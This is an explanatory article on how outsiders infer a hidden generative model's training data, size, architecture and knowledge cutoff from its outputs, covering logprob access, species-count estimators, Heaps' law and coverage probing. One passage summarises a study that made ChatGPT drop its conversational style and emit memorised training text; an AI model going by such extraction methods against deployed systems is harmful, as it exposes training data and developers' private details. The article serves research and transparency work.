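# Inferring a generative model's training data and architecture from its outputs

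## What an outside observer can see of a hidden model

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or other material. Its behaviour comes from fitting a very large set of numbers to examples. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The companies that make them advertise what the models can do and what they cost, but often don't disclose which texts or pictures they used for training, how large the model is, how it is designed internally, or what kind of feedback shaped its answers. Outsiders try to infer these details from the model's outputs. Studying a model only by sending it inputs and recording its outputs is called black-box probing.

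The best measure of how much developers withhold is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 items of information. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies and found a mean of 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the fall since 2024 may be due to the team rewriting the items for 2025 and making several of them harder to satisfy. But some companies did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, reported the amount of computation behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's public summary, lists six companies that earned no points for information about the model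 itself, which includes its size and architecture: Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

Several groups want the missing facts. A researcher comparing two models wants to know whether the better one was trained more cleverly or is just bigger. A regulator who has assessed a model needs some assurance that the company is still serving the same model a year later. Authors and publishers want to know whether a developer trained on their work, and the sums at stake can be large (Anthropic settled one copyright suit, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion). Customers could judge a model's price if they knew its size, which largely determines what it costs to run.

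### From text to probabilities

Before a language model processes text, a program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or single characters. Every token comes from a fixed list called the vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model passes the tokens through a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. The length of that vector is the model's hidden dimension, and the number of layers is its depth.

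After the last layer the model turns the final vector, h, into a score for every token that could come next. It does so by multiplying h by a large matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

z = Wh

The entries of z are the logits. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one. For token i, at temperature T,

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

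If only three tokens were possible and their logits were 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. At a temperature of 2, they would be about 63%, 23% and 14%. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution, so unlikely tokens turn up more often, while lowering it towards zero makes the model choose the most likely token almost every time. The system draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token.

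Interfaces that reveal probabilities usually give their natural logarithms, or logprobs. In the example at temperature 1, these are −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17. They differ from one another by exactly as much as the logits do, so an observer who has the logprobs can see the result of the model's last computation almost directly.

The numbers in W and in all the layers are the model's parameters. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion of them, with a hidden dimension of 4,096 and 32 layers. It is a dense model, meaning every parameter takes part in every prediction. In a mixture of experts, the layers contain many alternative blocks, and a small routing component sends each token through only a few. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters and uses about 22 billion of them per token, so either number can correctly describe its size.

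Developers set the parameters in two broad stages. During pretraining, they repeatedly adjust the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, using example responses, human preferences between responses, or automatic rewards for correct responses.

Many image generators start with random noise and remove it in steps, guided by a numerical encoding of the user's prompt. Others predict pieces of the picture one after another, much as a language model predicts tokens. With either kind, a commercial service normally returns the finished picture without any probabilities, so the observer has to work from how the picture looks.

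### What commercial interfaces return

How much an observer can learn depends first on the level of access. The most restricted interfaces return only text. Less restricted ones also return the logprob of each generated token, and still more open ones return the logprobs of several top candidates, commonly between 5 and 20. Observers can also learn from response times, which a provider cannot easily hide.

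An observer learns much more per query from token probabilities than from text alone. To estimate the probability of the 11% token in the example above from text, an observer has to send the same prompt repeatedly and count how often the token appears. After 100 tries, the estimate is still uncertain by about three percentage points, and shrinking that error tenfold takes 10,000 tries. A single logprob gives the probability to within a little noise.

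In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested whether logprobs can reveal that a provider has quietly altered a model. They used 290 deliberately modified versions of five open models. Comparing the logprobs of one output token, in reply to the one-letter prompt "x", gave an AUC of 0.915. (AUC is the probability that a test scores a random altered model above a random unaltered one; 0.5 is chance.) An established method that compares samples of text reached 0.670. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with logprobs and $146 with text.

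Access to logprobs was never universal, and it has been shrinking among leading models. In 2025 Chauvin and colleagues requested logprobs from the models on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and got them from 23% of the endpoints they could reach, including all of xAI's models and the GPT-4.1 series. Google added logprobs to Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud platform that July, and *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented the feature as a way for developers to see the model's choices. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that requests that worked one day failed the next. J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a fault, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and was told that the change was intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models".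 The older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

OpenAI has done the same with its most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, offers neither logprobs nor a custom temperature. Developers can use these features only with reasoning switched off, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna let developers switch reasoning off, but Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.

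Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* likewise tells developers to leave out temperature and the related sampling settings. Reasoning is always on in these models. The interface also rejects any request that supplies the opening words of the model's answer, which removes a convenient way to make a chat model continue a passage as it did in pretraining.

Some of the research relies on access that these changes have removed. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed their method for an interface that reveals one logprob per chosen token. They took this to be the least that a modern service gives, after providers had cut back access, perhaps in response to published attacks. They also set the temperature to 2, the highest value most services accept. GPT-6 Astra provides no logprobs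 and does not allow a temperature of 2. Such methods are more likely to work on older models, smaller models with reasoning turned off, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

An observer can still measure response time, but it is a crude signal because it depends on the provider's machines as well as the model. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a service tier that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times faster than the standard tier, so an observer judging by timing alone could mistake the same model for two very different ones.

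### Working backwards

If someone knew everything about how a company built and runs a model, they could in principle calculate how it will respond to any prompt. The observer has the reverse task, which mathematicians call an inverse problem: given the responses, recover something about the causes. Schematically,

output = F(query, training data, architecture, supervision, serving layer, chance)

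Supervision here means the signal used in training to indicate which outputs were good. The serving layer is everything between the model and the user, such as hidden instructions the provider places before the user's text, search tools, filters, and compression that makes the model cheaper to run. The observer controls the query and sees the output. They usually want to know one of the remaining terms, but the others are unknown too.

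In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) tries to estimate a model's number of parameters from how often it correctly supplies the next word in passages from famous works, such as *Alice in Wonderland*. The method relies on larger models memorising more text. But a low score has several possible explanations. The model may be small, or its training data may not have included the book. Heavy specialisation in programming may have erased literature the model had memorised, or a filter may be blocking the quotation.

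Nikolić handles this with two assumptions. The first is that very popular texts appear about equally often in every large training corpus, so differences in training data can be ignored. The second is that model size outweighs all remaining influences. The first is fairly plausible for *Alice in Wonderland*. The inference depends more on the second, which nobody outside the company can check directly for a closed model. For some properties, no set of queries could distinguish between the competing explanations.

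A hosted system may change while an observer is studying it. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. On one host, Fireworks, they flagged nine likely changes across 14 endpoints, a rate of 2.2 per endpoint per year. Readings drift even without such changes. GPT-4.1's logprobs for the prompt "x" fluctuated over two weeks, as logprobs tend to when a provider processes requests in varying batches and on different chips. An observer therefore needs repeated measurements, preferably close together in time.

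Nobody can write down F, so researchers estimate the part they need from a calibration set of models whose properties are public. They run the same queries on each of these models, fit a rule that links the responses to the known property, and apply the rule to the hidden model. Nikolić used 19 dense open models with between 8 and 405 billion parameters. To test the rule, he left out one model at a time, refitted the rule on the other 18, and predicted the size of the omitted model. Every prediction fell between half and twice the true size.

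That is a respectable result, but it is evidence only about models that resemble the 19. Ellis and colleagues found a similar limit when they fitted a single line relating response time to a model's dimensions. Most of their open models lay close to the line, but the Qwen 3.5 family followed a different slope, so using the line would give wrong estimates for a hidden model built in that style. An observer who does not know the architecture cannot easily tell which slope applies.

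Calibration is harder still for training data, because developers of open models disclose a model's size but generally not its corpus. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. A few developers do publish everything, including a Swiss public consortium that released its national model's weights, data and training code. Researchers therefore have to calibrate inferences about data on this much smaller group, or on models they train for the purpose.

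The answers also vary in precision. A point estimate gives a single best figure, such as 200 billion parameters, while a ranking says only that one model is larger than another. Ranking a hidden model above one of known size, say 111 billion parameters, gives a lower bound on its size. Nikolić gives only a lower bound when a model is, or might be, a mixture of experts, because such a model uses only part of its network for each prediction and its memory tends to look like that of a smaller dense model.

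Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, a mixture of experts, is publicly known to have a trillion parameters. Nikolić's fitted curve puts it at 198 billion, too low by a factor of five. His more cautious lower bound of 111 billion is correct but loose, since it would also be correct for a model a ninth of the size.

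## Estimating vocabulary and corpus size from repeated samples

An outsider can probe a hidden model simply by sending it the same prompt many times and counting the different answers. This needs only text, so it still works on services that have withdrawn logprobs. Statistical formulas then estimate the model's support size, which is the number of distinct outputs it can produce with non-negligible probability, including those not yet seen. If the outputs are words, the support size is a rough stand-in for lexical coverage, the set of words that occurred in the training data often enough for the model to learn them. Since larger collections of text contain more different words, one might hope to estimate the size of the training corpus too.

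Estimating vocabulary size relies on old, well-understood statistics that ecologists use to count species, but the inference from vocabulary size to corpus size is much weaker.

### Counting duplicates

In a room of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly over 50%, which surprises most people because there are so many possible birthdays. With M equally likely outcomes, the chance of at least one repeat among s draws is about

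1 − exp(−s² / 2M)

This reaches 50% when s is about 1.2 times the square root of M. An observer can run the calculation backwards. If batches of s outputs contain a duplicate about half the time, the support size is somewhere near s². (The formula gives 0.72 s², but the method is too rough for the difference to matter.)

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, applied this test to generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator in which one network makes images while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Two generated images almost never match pixel for pixel, so Arora and Zhang used a program to pick out the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, then checked them by eye for duplicates.

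They trained their models on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For two closely related designs, DCGAN and MIX+DCGAN, a batch of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time, which suggests a support size of about 160,000 distinct faces. A third design, ALI, needed batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million. The estimates differ by a factor of six even though the training images were the same. As estimates of training-set size, they are slightly low for the first two models and five times too high for the third. Izutov (2018), in *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs*, trained another design on 20,000 faces and estimated a support three times that size. The ratio of support size to training-set size varies too much across these models for an observer to calibrate it on known models and apply it to a hidden one.

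Architecture accounts for some of the variation. When Arora and Zhang enlarged the discriminator and kept their other settings fixed, the estimated support grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. But the estimates also varied between classes within a single GAN trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with 6,000 in each of ten classes. Batches of 50 produced duplicate cars or frogs, while aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships took batches of 500. Squaring those batch sizes gives estimated supports of 2,500 and 250,000, a hundredfold difference between classes with equal numbers of pictures.

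The test also assumes that all outputs are about equally likely. If a single image accounts for 10% of a model's output, 20 samples will probably contain it at least twice, however many other images the model can make. Arora and Zhang found a mild case of this in a model trained on bedrooms, where 43 of 900 pictures had the same noise pattern. They argue that this unevenness is itself a failure of training, which is fair if the aim is to judge the generator but less helpful for finding out what it learned from.

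The estimate also depends on what counts as a duplicate. Arora and Zhang treat their figures as upper bounds on the support, because a better measure of similarity could only have found more duplicates. *GAIT* (2019) automates the judgement with a similarity threshold. On 1,000 real images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the chosen threshold gives an estimate of about 10, which is sensible as a count of the kinds of digit but would be far too low as a count of the images in the collection.

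### Counting what appeared only once

The birthday test uses only the presence or absence of duplicates. Good-Turing estimation also uses how often each item appeared. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. If n₁ items appeared exactly once in a sample of s draws, then

probability that the next draw is new ≈ n₁ / s

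To see why, we can set aside one draw at a time. That draw would have been new, given the others, only if its item appeared nowhere else in the sample, which is true of exactly n₁ of the s draws.

The Good–Turing estimate gives the total probability of the unseen items, not their number. Suppose 10,000 draws yield 2,000 different words, of which 300 appeared once and 100 appeared twice. The unseen words have a combined probability of about 3%. Several hundred rare words could make up that 3%, and so could ten million extremely rare ones.

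The statistician Anne Chao published a way to get a minimum number in 1984. Her estimator, now called Chao1, adds a term to the number of distinct items seen, D:

total ≥ D + n₁² / (2n₂)

where n₂ is the number of items seen exactly twice. In the example this is 2,000 + 300² / 200, or 2,450 words. The reasoning is that if many items appeared once and few appeared twice, most of the rare items are so rare that many others must have escaped altogether. The result is exact, on average, if the rare items are all equally likely. If some are much rarer than others, the true total is higher, and the formula puts no ceiling on it.

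A related question is how many new items a further period of sampling would produce. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) describes a famous example. In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. The Good-Toulmin formula, a later improvement on Fisher's answer, alternately adds and subtracts these counts (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on), which gives an estimate of 75 new species.

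For a second expedition t times as long as the first, the formula multiplies the number of species caught i times by t to the power i. This is harmless while t is at most 1. But for an expedition twice as long, the six species that Corbet caught 15 times would contribute 6 × 2¹⁵, or about 197,000 new species, which other huge terms must cancel. Smoothed versions of the formula shrink these multipliers. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that smoothing keeps the estimate reliable for t up to a multiple of the logarithm of the sample size, and that no method can guarantee a longer range for every distribution.

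That limit matters because an observer of a hidden model usually wants the total, which lies at the far end of the range. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, warns against confusing how much one could discover with how much one will discover. To predict far ahead, Eriksson has to assume that the probabilities of rare items shrink according to a power law. With a hidden model, nobody can check that assumption for items that have never appeared.

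### Extrapolating the total of memorised text

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tried this on text that language models memorise word for word. They generated a billion tokens from each of several open models and searched the training data for matches at least 50 tokens long. They then asked how many different memorised passages would emerge if they kept generating text indefinitely.

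Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method was tried first, but its estimates were far too low because it assumes that all fish are equally easy to catch, while a model produces some passages much more readily than others. Good-Turing was therefore applied repeatedly, each time drawing a simulated next passage from the estimated probabilities and updating the counts.

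Good-Turing extrapolation did better, but it still greatly underestimated the number of memorised sequences when tested. GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with six billion parameters, produced 591,475 distinct memorised sequences in its first billion tokens. Extrapolating from these gave an estimate of 3.6 million. Generating 500 times more text produced over 30 million, which is still only a lower bound on the total. Chao1 and two other estimators gave weaker lower bounds than Good-Turing.

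Nasr and colleagues then tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It repeated almost no training text in normal conversation, but they found a way to make it abandon its conversational style, and $200 of queries yielded more than 10,000 memorised examples. From these, Good-Turing gave a lower bound of 1.5 million memorised sequences in total. The team advised against using this figure because the sample was far too small. With GPT-Neo 6B, the estimate had settled only after they had extracted 500 million examples. They suggested that ChatGPT's real total was probably in the hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text. This assumes that new examples become rarer at roughly the same rate for ChatGPT as for GPT-Neo, which was a guess, since ChatGPT's size and training were secret.

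Both figures also count only text that the team could recognise. For closed models, they compared outputs with nine terabytes of public web data. When they checked 494 outputs by hand with a search engine, they found 150 on the web, while their own collection contained only 70 of them.

The size of the corpus cannot be determined even from an exact total of the sequences a model has memorized. Nasr and colleagues tested several models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, and extrapolated totals ranging from 2.1 million sequences for the smallest GPT-Neo to 6.8 million for the larger Pythia. A long verbatim match can help show that a developer trained on a particular work, but the number of such matches depends heavily on the model's size and on how many times it passed over the data.

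Nobody seems to have published a comparable extrapolation for a newer commercial model. Later work on the estimator points to the same bias. *Forking* (2026) tests a Good-Turing estimate of how often a familiar context in natural text will have a new continuation. The estimate follows the trend closely but is too low. An older study, *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language*, also finds errors when it tests Good-Turing on word sequences. It suggests that they arise because the method assumes independent draws, whereas a word that has just appeared is likely to appear again soon.

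### How many theorems can a model list?

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) used the same family of estimators to measure knowledge. Its method, KnowSum, prompts a model 30,000 times, at a temperature of 1, to list 20 mathematical theorems. A program looks up each name in Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites, discards those it cannot find, and merges different names for the same theorem. A smoothed Good-Toulmin formula then estimates how many more theorems would appear in 100 times as many queries.

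| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the extrapolation can change how models rank. GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total, which they say is consistent with its larger training corpus.

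This is hard to accept as a measure of knowledge given the rest of the table, where a Llama model with three billion parameters has over six times as many theorems as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest commercial models of its time. It is much more likely that Claude knew the theorems and kept listing the same ones. Another of the team's experiments supports this. They asked each model 1,000 times what job a language model might dream of having, and the small Llama gave 770 different answers while DeepSeek-V3 gave seven. But when the team used 340 different biomedical questions and counted the relevant subject keywords in the documents each model retrieved, DeepSeek-V3 came first with 2,260 and the small Llama last with 79. That task also tests skill at writing search queries, so it isn't a clean comparison, but it shows that a model's variety on one repeated prompt may have little to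 do with what it can do on others.

The published totals extrapolate to 100 times beyond the observed sample, but Li and colleagues tested their method only up to three times beyond it. They hid part of their data and predicted how many new theorems it contained, and those predictions were good. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the range of reliable extrapolation grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, which is about 13 for the 600,000 theorem names requested from each model. A hundredfold extrapolation could still be accurate here, but the validation doesn't show that it is.

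Li and colleagues note that their estimates level off once the extrapolation reaches about 80-fold. The formula would level off whether or not the models were running out of theorems. It uses only the counts of items seen up to k times, with k usually set to 8, and for a fixed k the weights on those counts approach fixed values as the extrapolation gets longer.

Finally, the names come in lists of 20, and a model tends not to repeat a name within a list, so the 20 names are not independent draws. For data like this, Eriksson treats each set as the independent unit, as when someone buys trading cards in packs. Some of his guarantees still hold, but he leaves open how to calculate the usual error margins.

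### From vocabulary to corpus size

Suppose that an observer did somehow obtain a reliable count of the words a model knows. Heaps' law is the natural way to turn it into a corpus size. It is an empirical rule for how the number of distinct words, V, grows with the total number of words in a text, N:

V = K N^b

K and b are constants fitted to the text in question. Because b is below 1, new words become rarer as the text gets longer. Solving for N gives

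N = (V / K)^(1/b)

Suppose a model knows a million distinct words and K is 40. The corpus then has about 600 million words if b is 0.5, but about 20 million if b is 0.6, so a small change in the exponent changes the estimate by a factor of 30. In practice, K is uncertain too. *Heaps' Law in GPT-Neo Large Language Model Emulated Corpora* (Lai, Randhawa and Sheridan, 2023) cites typical ranges for English of 10 to 100 for K and 0.4 to 0.6 for b. Within those ranges, a vocabulary of a million words could correspond to anything from about 5 million to 3 trillion words of training text.

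An observer could narrow this down by fitting K and b to text that resembles the training data, but the observer doesn't know what the training data resembles, and the constants differ between languages and subjects. They also change with scale. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) cites an analysis of texts of up to about a billion words in which the exponent never rose as the text grew, and it levelled off in the largest texts of every language. Modern training corpora run to trillions of words, so the observer would have to extend a curve fitted to a smaller collection well past the point where it starts to bend.

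No one appears to have tested this inversion on a generative model. The closest experiment is by Lai and colleagues, who gave three sizes of GPT-Neo the first five words of each of 500,000 medical abstracts and had the models write the rest. The vocabulary of the generated text followed Heaps' law but grew faster than that of the real abstracts. The real abstracts contained 811,000 distinct words in about 72 million words of text. The smallest model produced 1.83 million distinct words in 64 million words, and the largest produced 1.21 million in about the same amount of text.

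Their figures allow a rough version of the missing test. Fitting the law to the real abstracts gives K = 7.80 and b = 0.638. With these values, the models' vocabularies imply a corpus of about 262 million words for the smallest model, 151 million for the middle one and 137 million for the largest. All three trained on the Pile, which at 825 gibibytes must hold over a hundred billion words. Some of the shortfall is expected because the models were writing only medical abstracts and the calculation leaves out words that had not yet appeared. The order of the estimates is more telling, because the models had the same training data but the estimate for the smallest is nearly twice the estimate for the largest.

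The reason is that the smallest model made up words. About 1.48 million of its 1.83 million distinct words appeared only once, and Lai and colleagues report that a significant portion were not recognisable words. Language models can do this by joining word fragments in combinations that never occurred in training.

### Why the rare outputs mislead

Good-Turing, Chao1 and KnowSum all depend heavily on the items that appeared once or twice. In a sample from a language model, factors unrelated to the training corpus affect these items most.

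Invented words inflate Chao1 disproportionately because the formula squares the number of items seen once. In the earlier example, suppose that 100 of the 300 words seen once were nonsense. Without them the estimate would be 1,900 + 200² / 200, or 2,100 words, so the 100 inventions added 350 words to the estimate. Chao1 is still a lower bound on the number of words the model can produce, but not on the number it learned. Checking each item against a dictionary or database removes most inventions, but also discards genuine words missing from that source.

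Recombination is harder to filter out because the individual parts are real. *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a model trained on 53,506 records of people, each a combination of personal attributes. The model produced 288,862 different combinations in about a million generated records. The full population that the training records came from had only 264,005, so at least 24,000 of the model's combinations matched nobody in it. A variational autoencoder, another kind of generator, typically produced even more combinations in the same number of records.

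Post-training, by contrast, often makes a model's answers less varied. In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025), people and chat models listed words that begin with a given letter, a standard psychological task. The people produced 476 different words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run repeatedly to simulate the participants, produced 226 with its reasoning mode off, and Anthropic's models consistently produced fewer with reasoning on. These models know far more words than that. Many of the newest commercial models always reason before answering, so estimates from repeated prompts may be even lower for them, but the experiment covered only older models.

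Comparisons with human writing don't yield a simple correction. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) finds less variety among rare words in model text in all nine datasets it examines. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) reports that model text had a more varied vocabulary than human text, even on a measure designed to allow for its greater length. Models also differ from one another. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), ChatGPT 5.1 spread its word use more evenly than Gemini 2.5 but produced fewer of the one-off words that the estimators count.

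Sampling settings and prompts also affect the estimates. Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions, longer lists and a higher temperature all raised both the number of theorems they saw and the estimated total. Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *Zipf's and Heaps' Laws for Tokens and LLM-generated Texts*, generated long texts from open models at a range of temperatures. At low temperatures the models soon fell into repetition and stopped producing new tokens, while at high temperatures they wrote gibberish. Heaps' law held only in a narrow band between the two, and instruction tuning usually moved that band to higher temperatures. He also found that the training corpus and the architecture influenced these word statistics much less than the temperature did. This makes it harder to infer the corpus from the vocabulary curve, particularly on services such as GPT-6 Astra that don't let the user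 choose the temperature.

Repeated sampling is more reliable for detecting that a provider has changed its service. To find out what a model has learned, it is usually better to query it directly about chosen words and facts than to wait for them to appear in its outputs.

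## Testing which words, facts and languages a model has learned

To test whether a model has learned about a subject, an observer can list words, names, facts or concepts and ask the model about each one. The observer scores the answers and infers that the items the model handled well were probably common in its training data and that the others were probably rare or missing. Such coverage probing needs only the model's text output, or its pictures for an image model. Unlike repeated sampling, it doesn't depend on which words the model happens to produce.

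Experiments on open models support this reasoning when the observer averages over many items. The reasoning is much less reliable for a single item, because a model can fail to produce a fact it has stored and can correctly answer a question about something absent from its training data.

### How frequency affects accuracy

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested how a fact's frequency in the training data relates to a model's accuracy, using models whose training data is public. For each quiz question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around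 10,000.

The counts are rough, because when the team read one matching document for each of 300 questions, only a third of the documents had enough information to answer the question.

People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, the opposite of the models' pattern, so the models' lower accuracy on obscure facts probably isn't just because those questions are harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice on C4, a public collection of web text. The second time, they left out every matching document for a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many matching documents and barely changed on those that had had few. This is good evidence that frequency itself affects accuracy.

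Later studies used OLMo, a family of models with public training data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency strongly predicts recall across languages, and that the link appears early in training. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measured how closely a simple linear rule could reproduce the model's internal step from one name in a fact to the other. This closeness correlated at 0.82 with the number of times the two names appear together, but at only 0.66 with the frequency of the first name and 0.59 with that of the second. So an observer who finds that a model has learned a fact can infer more about how often the two names appeared together than about how often either one appeared.

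A single answer is weak evidence of how common a topic was in the training data. Suppose, based on the BLOOM figures, that a topic has either around 10 relevant documents per question, giving a 25% chance of a correct answer, or around 10,000, giving a 55% chance. One correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of the higher count by 55/25, or 2.2, and one wrong answer multiplies them by 45/75, or 0.6. If the observer asks 20 independent questions and the model gets 11 right, the odds are multiplied by 2.2¹¹ × 0.6⁹, or about 59.

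That calculation assumes the observer knows how accuracy varies with frequency for this model, and the relationship depends heavily on model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model. A large model trained on a few mentions of a fact can therefore score as well as a small model trained on many, so some researchers instead use factual accuracy to estimate model size. Comparing one model's accuracy across several subjects avoids this problem.

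An observer also needs some idea of how often each fact appears in ordinary training data, which public collections can provide. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents for the same questions in five of these collections, and the rank correlations between the counts were 0.87 to 0.97. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) investigates whether counts from OLMo's corpus can stand in for the undisclosed data behind Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. If they can, that helps with calibration. But two developers with quite different web collections would then have nearly the same ranking of common and rare facts, so a model's accuracy on general knowledge would be weak evidence of which collection it was trained on.

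### How many pictures a model needs

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) looked for the number of training images at which an image generator begins to imitate a person's face or an artist's style. They compared people and artists who already had different numbers of pictures in the training data of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Training many models with different numbers of pictures of one person would have been more direct, but would have cost an estimated $10 million.

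The researchers used four lists of 400 names each. For each name, they estimated how many training images actually showed the person or style, because on average only about 60% of the images captioned with a name did. They then generated 1,000 pictures per name and used a recognition program to compare them with the training images. They sorted the names by estimated number of training images and used an algorithm to find where the similarity scores jumped.

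| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical art styles | Modern art styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

Verma and colleagues summarise these thresholds as 200 to 600 images, although the lowest they report is 112. In a check with 15 human raters, the celebrity threshold correctly separated recognisable from unrecognisable faces 82.5% of the time.

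If a hidden model draws a convincing portrait of a minor politician, these results suggest that its developer trained it on at least a few hundred pictures of that person. But this inference can easily be wrong. The actress Thandiwe Newton seemed to have only 172 images, well below the threshold, yet the model imitated her well. Another 12,177 images used the earlier spelling of her name, Thandie Newton. Cacee Cobb had 706 images, but the model imitated her badly, probably because she was alone in only six of them. An observer could wrongly conclude that the training data didn't include her.

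The thresholds also differ between versions of Stable Diffusion, which the team attributes to the component that processes the prompt. A current commercial generator could have quite different thresholds. A developer or user can also teach a model one person's face by training it further on a handful of pictures, so even a very good likeness doesn't prove that the original training set contained hundreds of pictures of that person.

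### Dating the training data

If the facts on the list have dates, an observer can look for the date when a model's knowledge ends. Developers often publish a single date for this knowledge cutoff, but the actual cutoff can differ greatly between sources in the training data.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023. They measured how predictable each version was to a model, using perplexity:

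perplexity = exp(−average logprob per token)

Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. The team defined the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia as the month with the lowest average perplexity.

For models trained on the Pile, the method gave March 2020, the month when the Pile's creators copied Wikipedia. For RedPajama, another open model, it gave mid-2019, although the developers had included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. The estimate was too early because the web crawls in the training data contained many old copies of Wikipedia articles, which the developers' software for removing duplicates had missed. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were from before 2023.

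The developers of a third model, FalconRW, had excluded Wikipedia's own site. Its perplexity was still lowest for versions from around January 2020, because other websites reproduce Wikipedia's text. Coverage probing can therefore show that a model learned some material without showing where the developer got it.

This method needs the probability of every token in a text the observer supplies, and closed services generally don't return those probabilities. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) devised an alternative, *LLMLagBench*, that needs only the model's written answers. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, then hand-picked 1,713 about unpredictable events, such as the date of an actor's death. Each answer received a score from 0 to 2. They then used an algorithm to search for dates when a model's average score changed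 abruptly.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

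Many models had two changes, which Pęzik and colleagues suggest may correspond to different phases of training. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, may have got most of its knowledge from before early 2023, with a smaller update afterwards.

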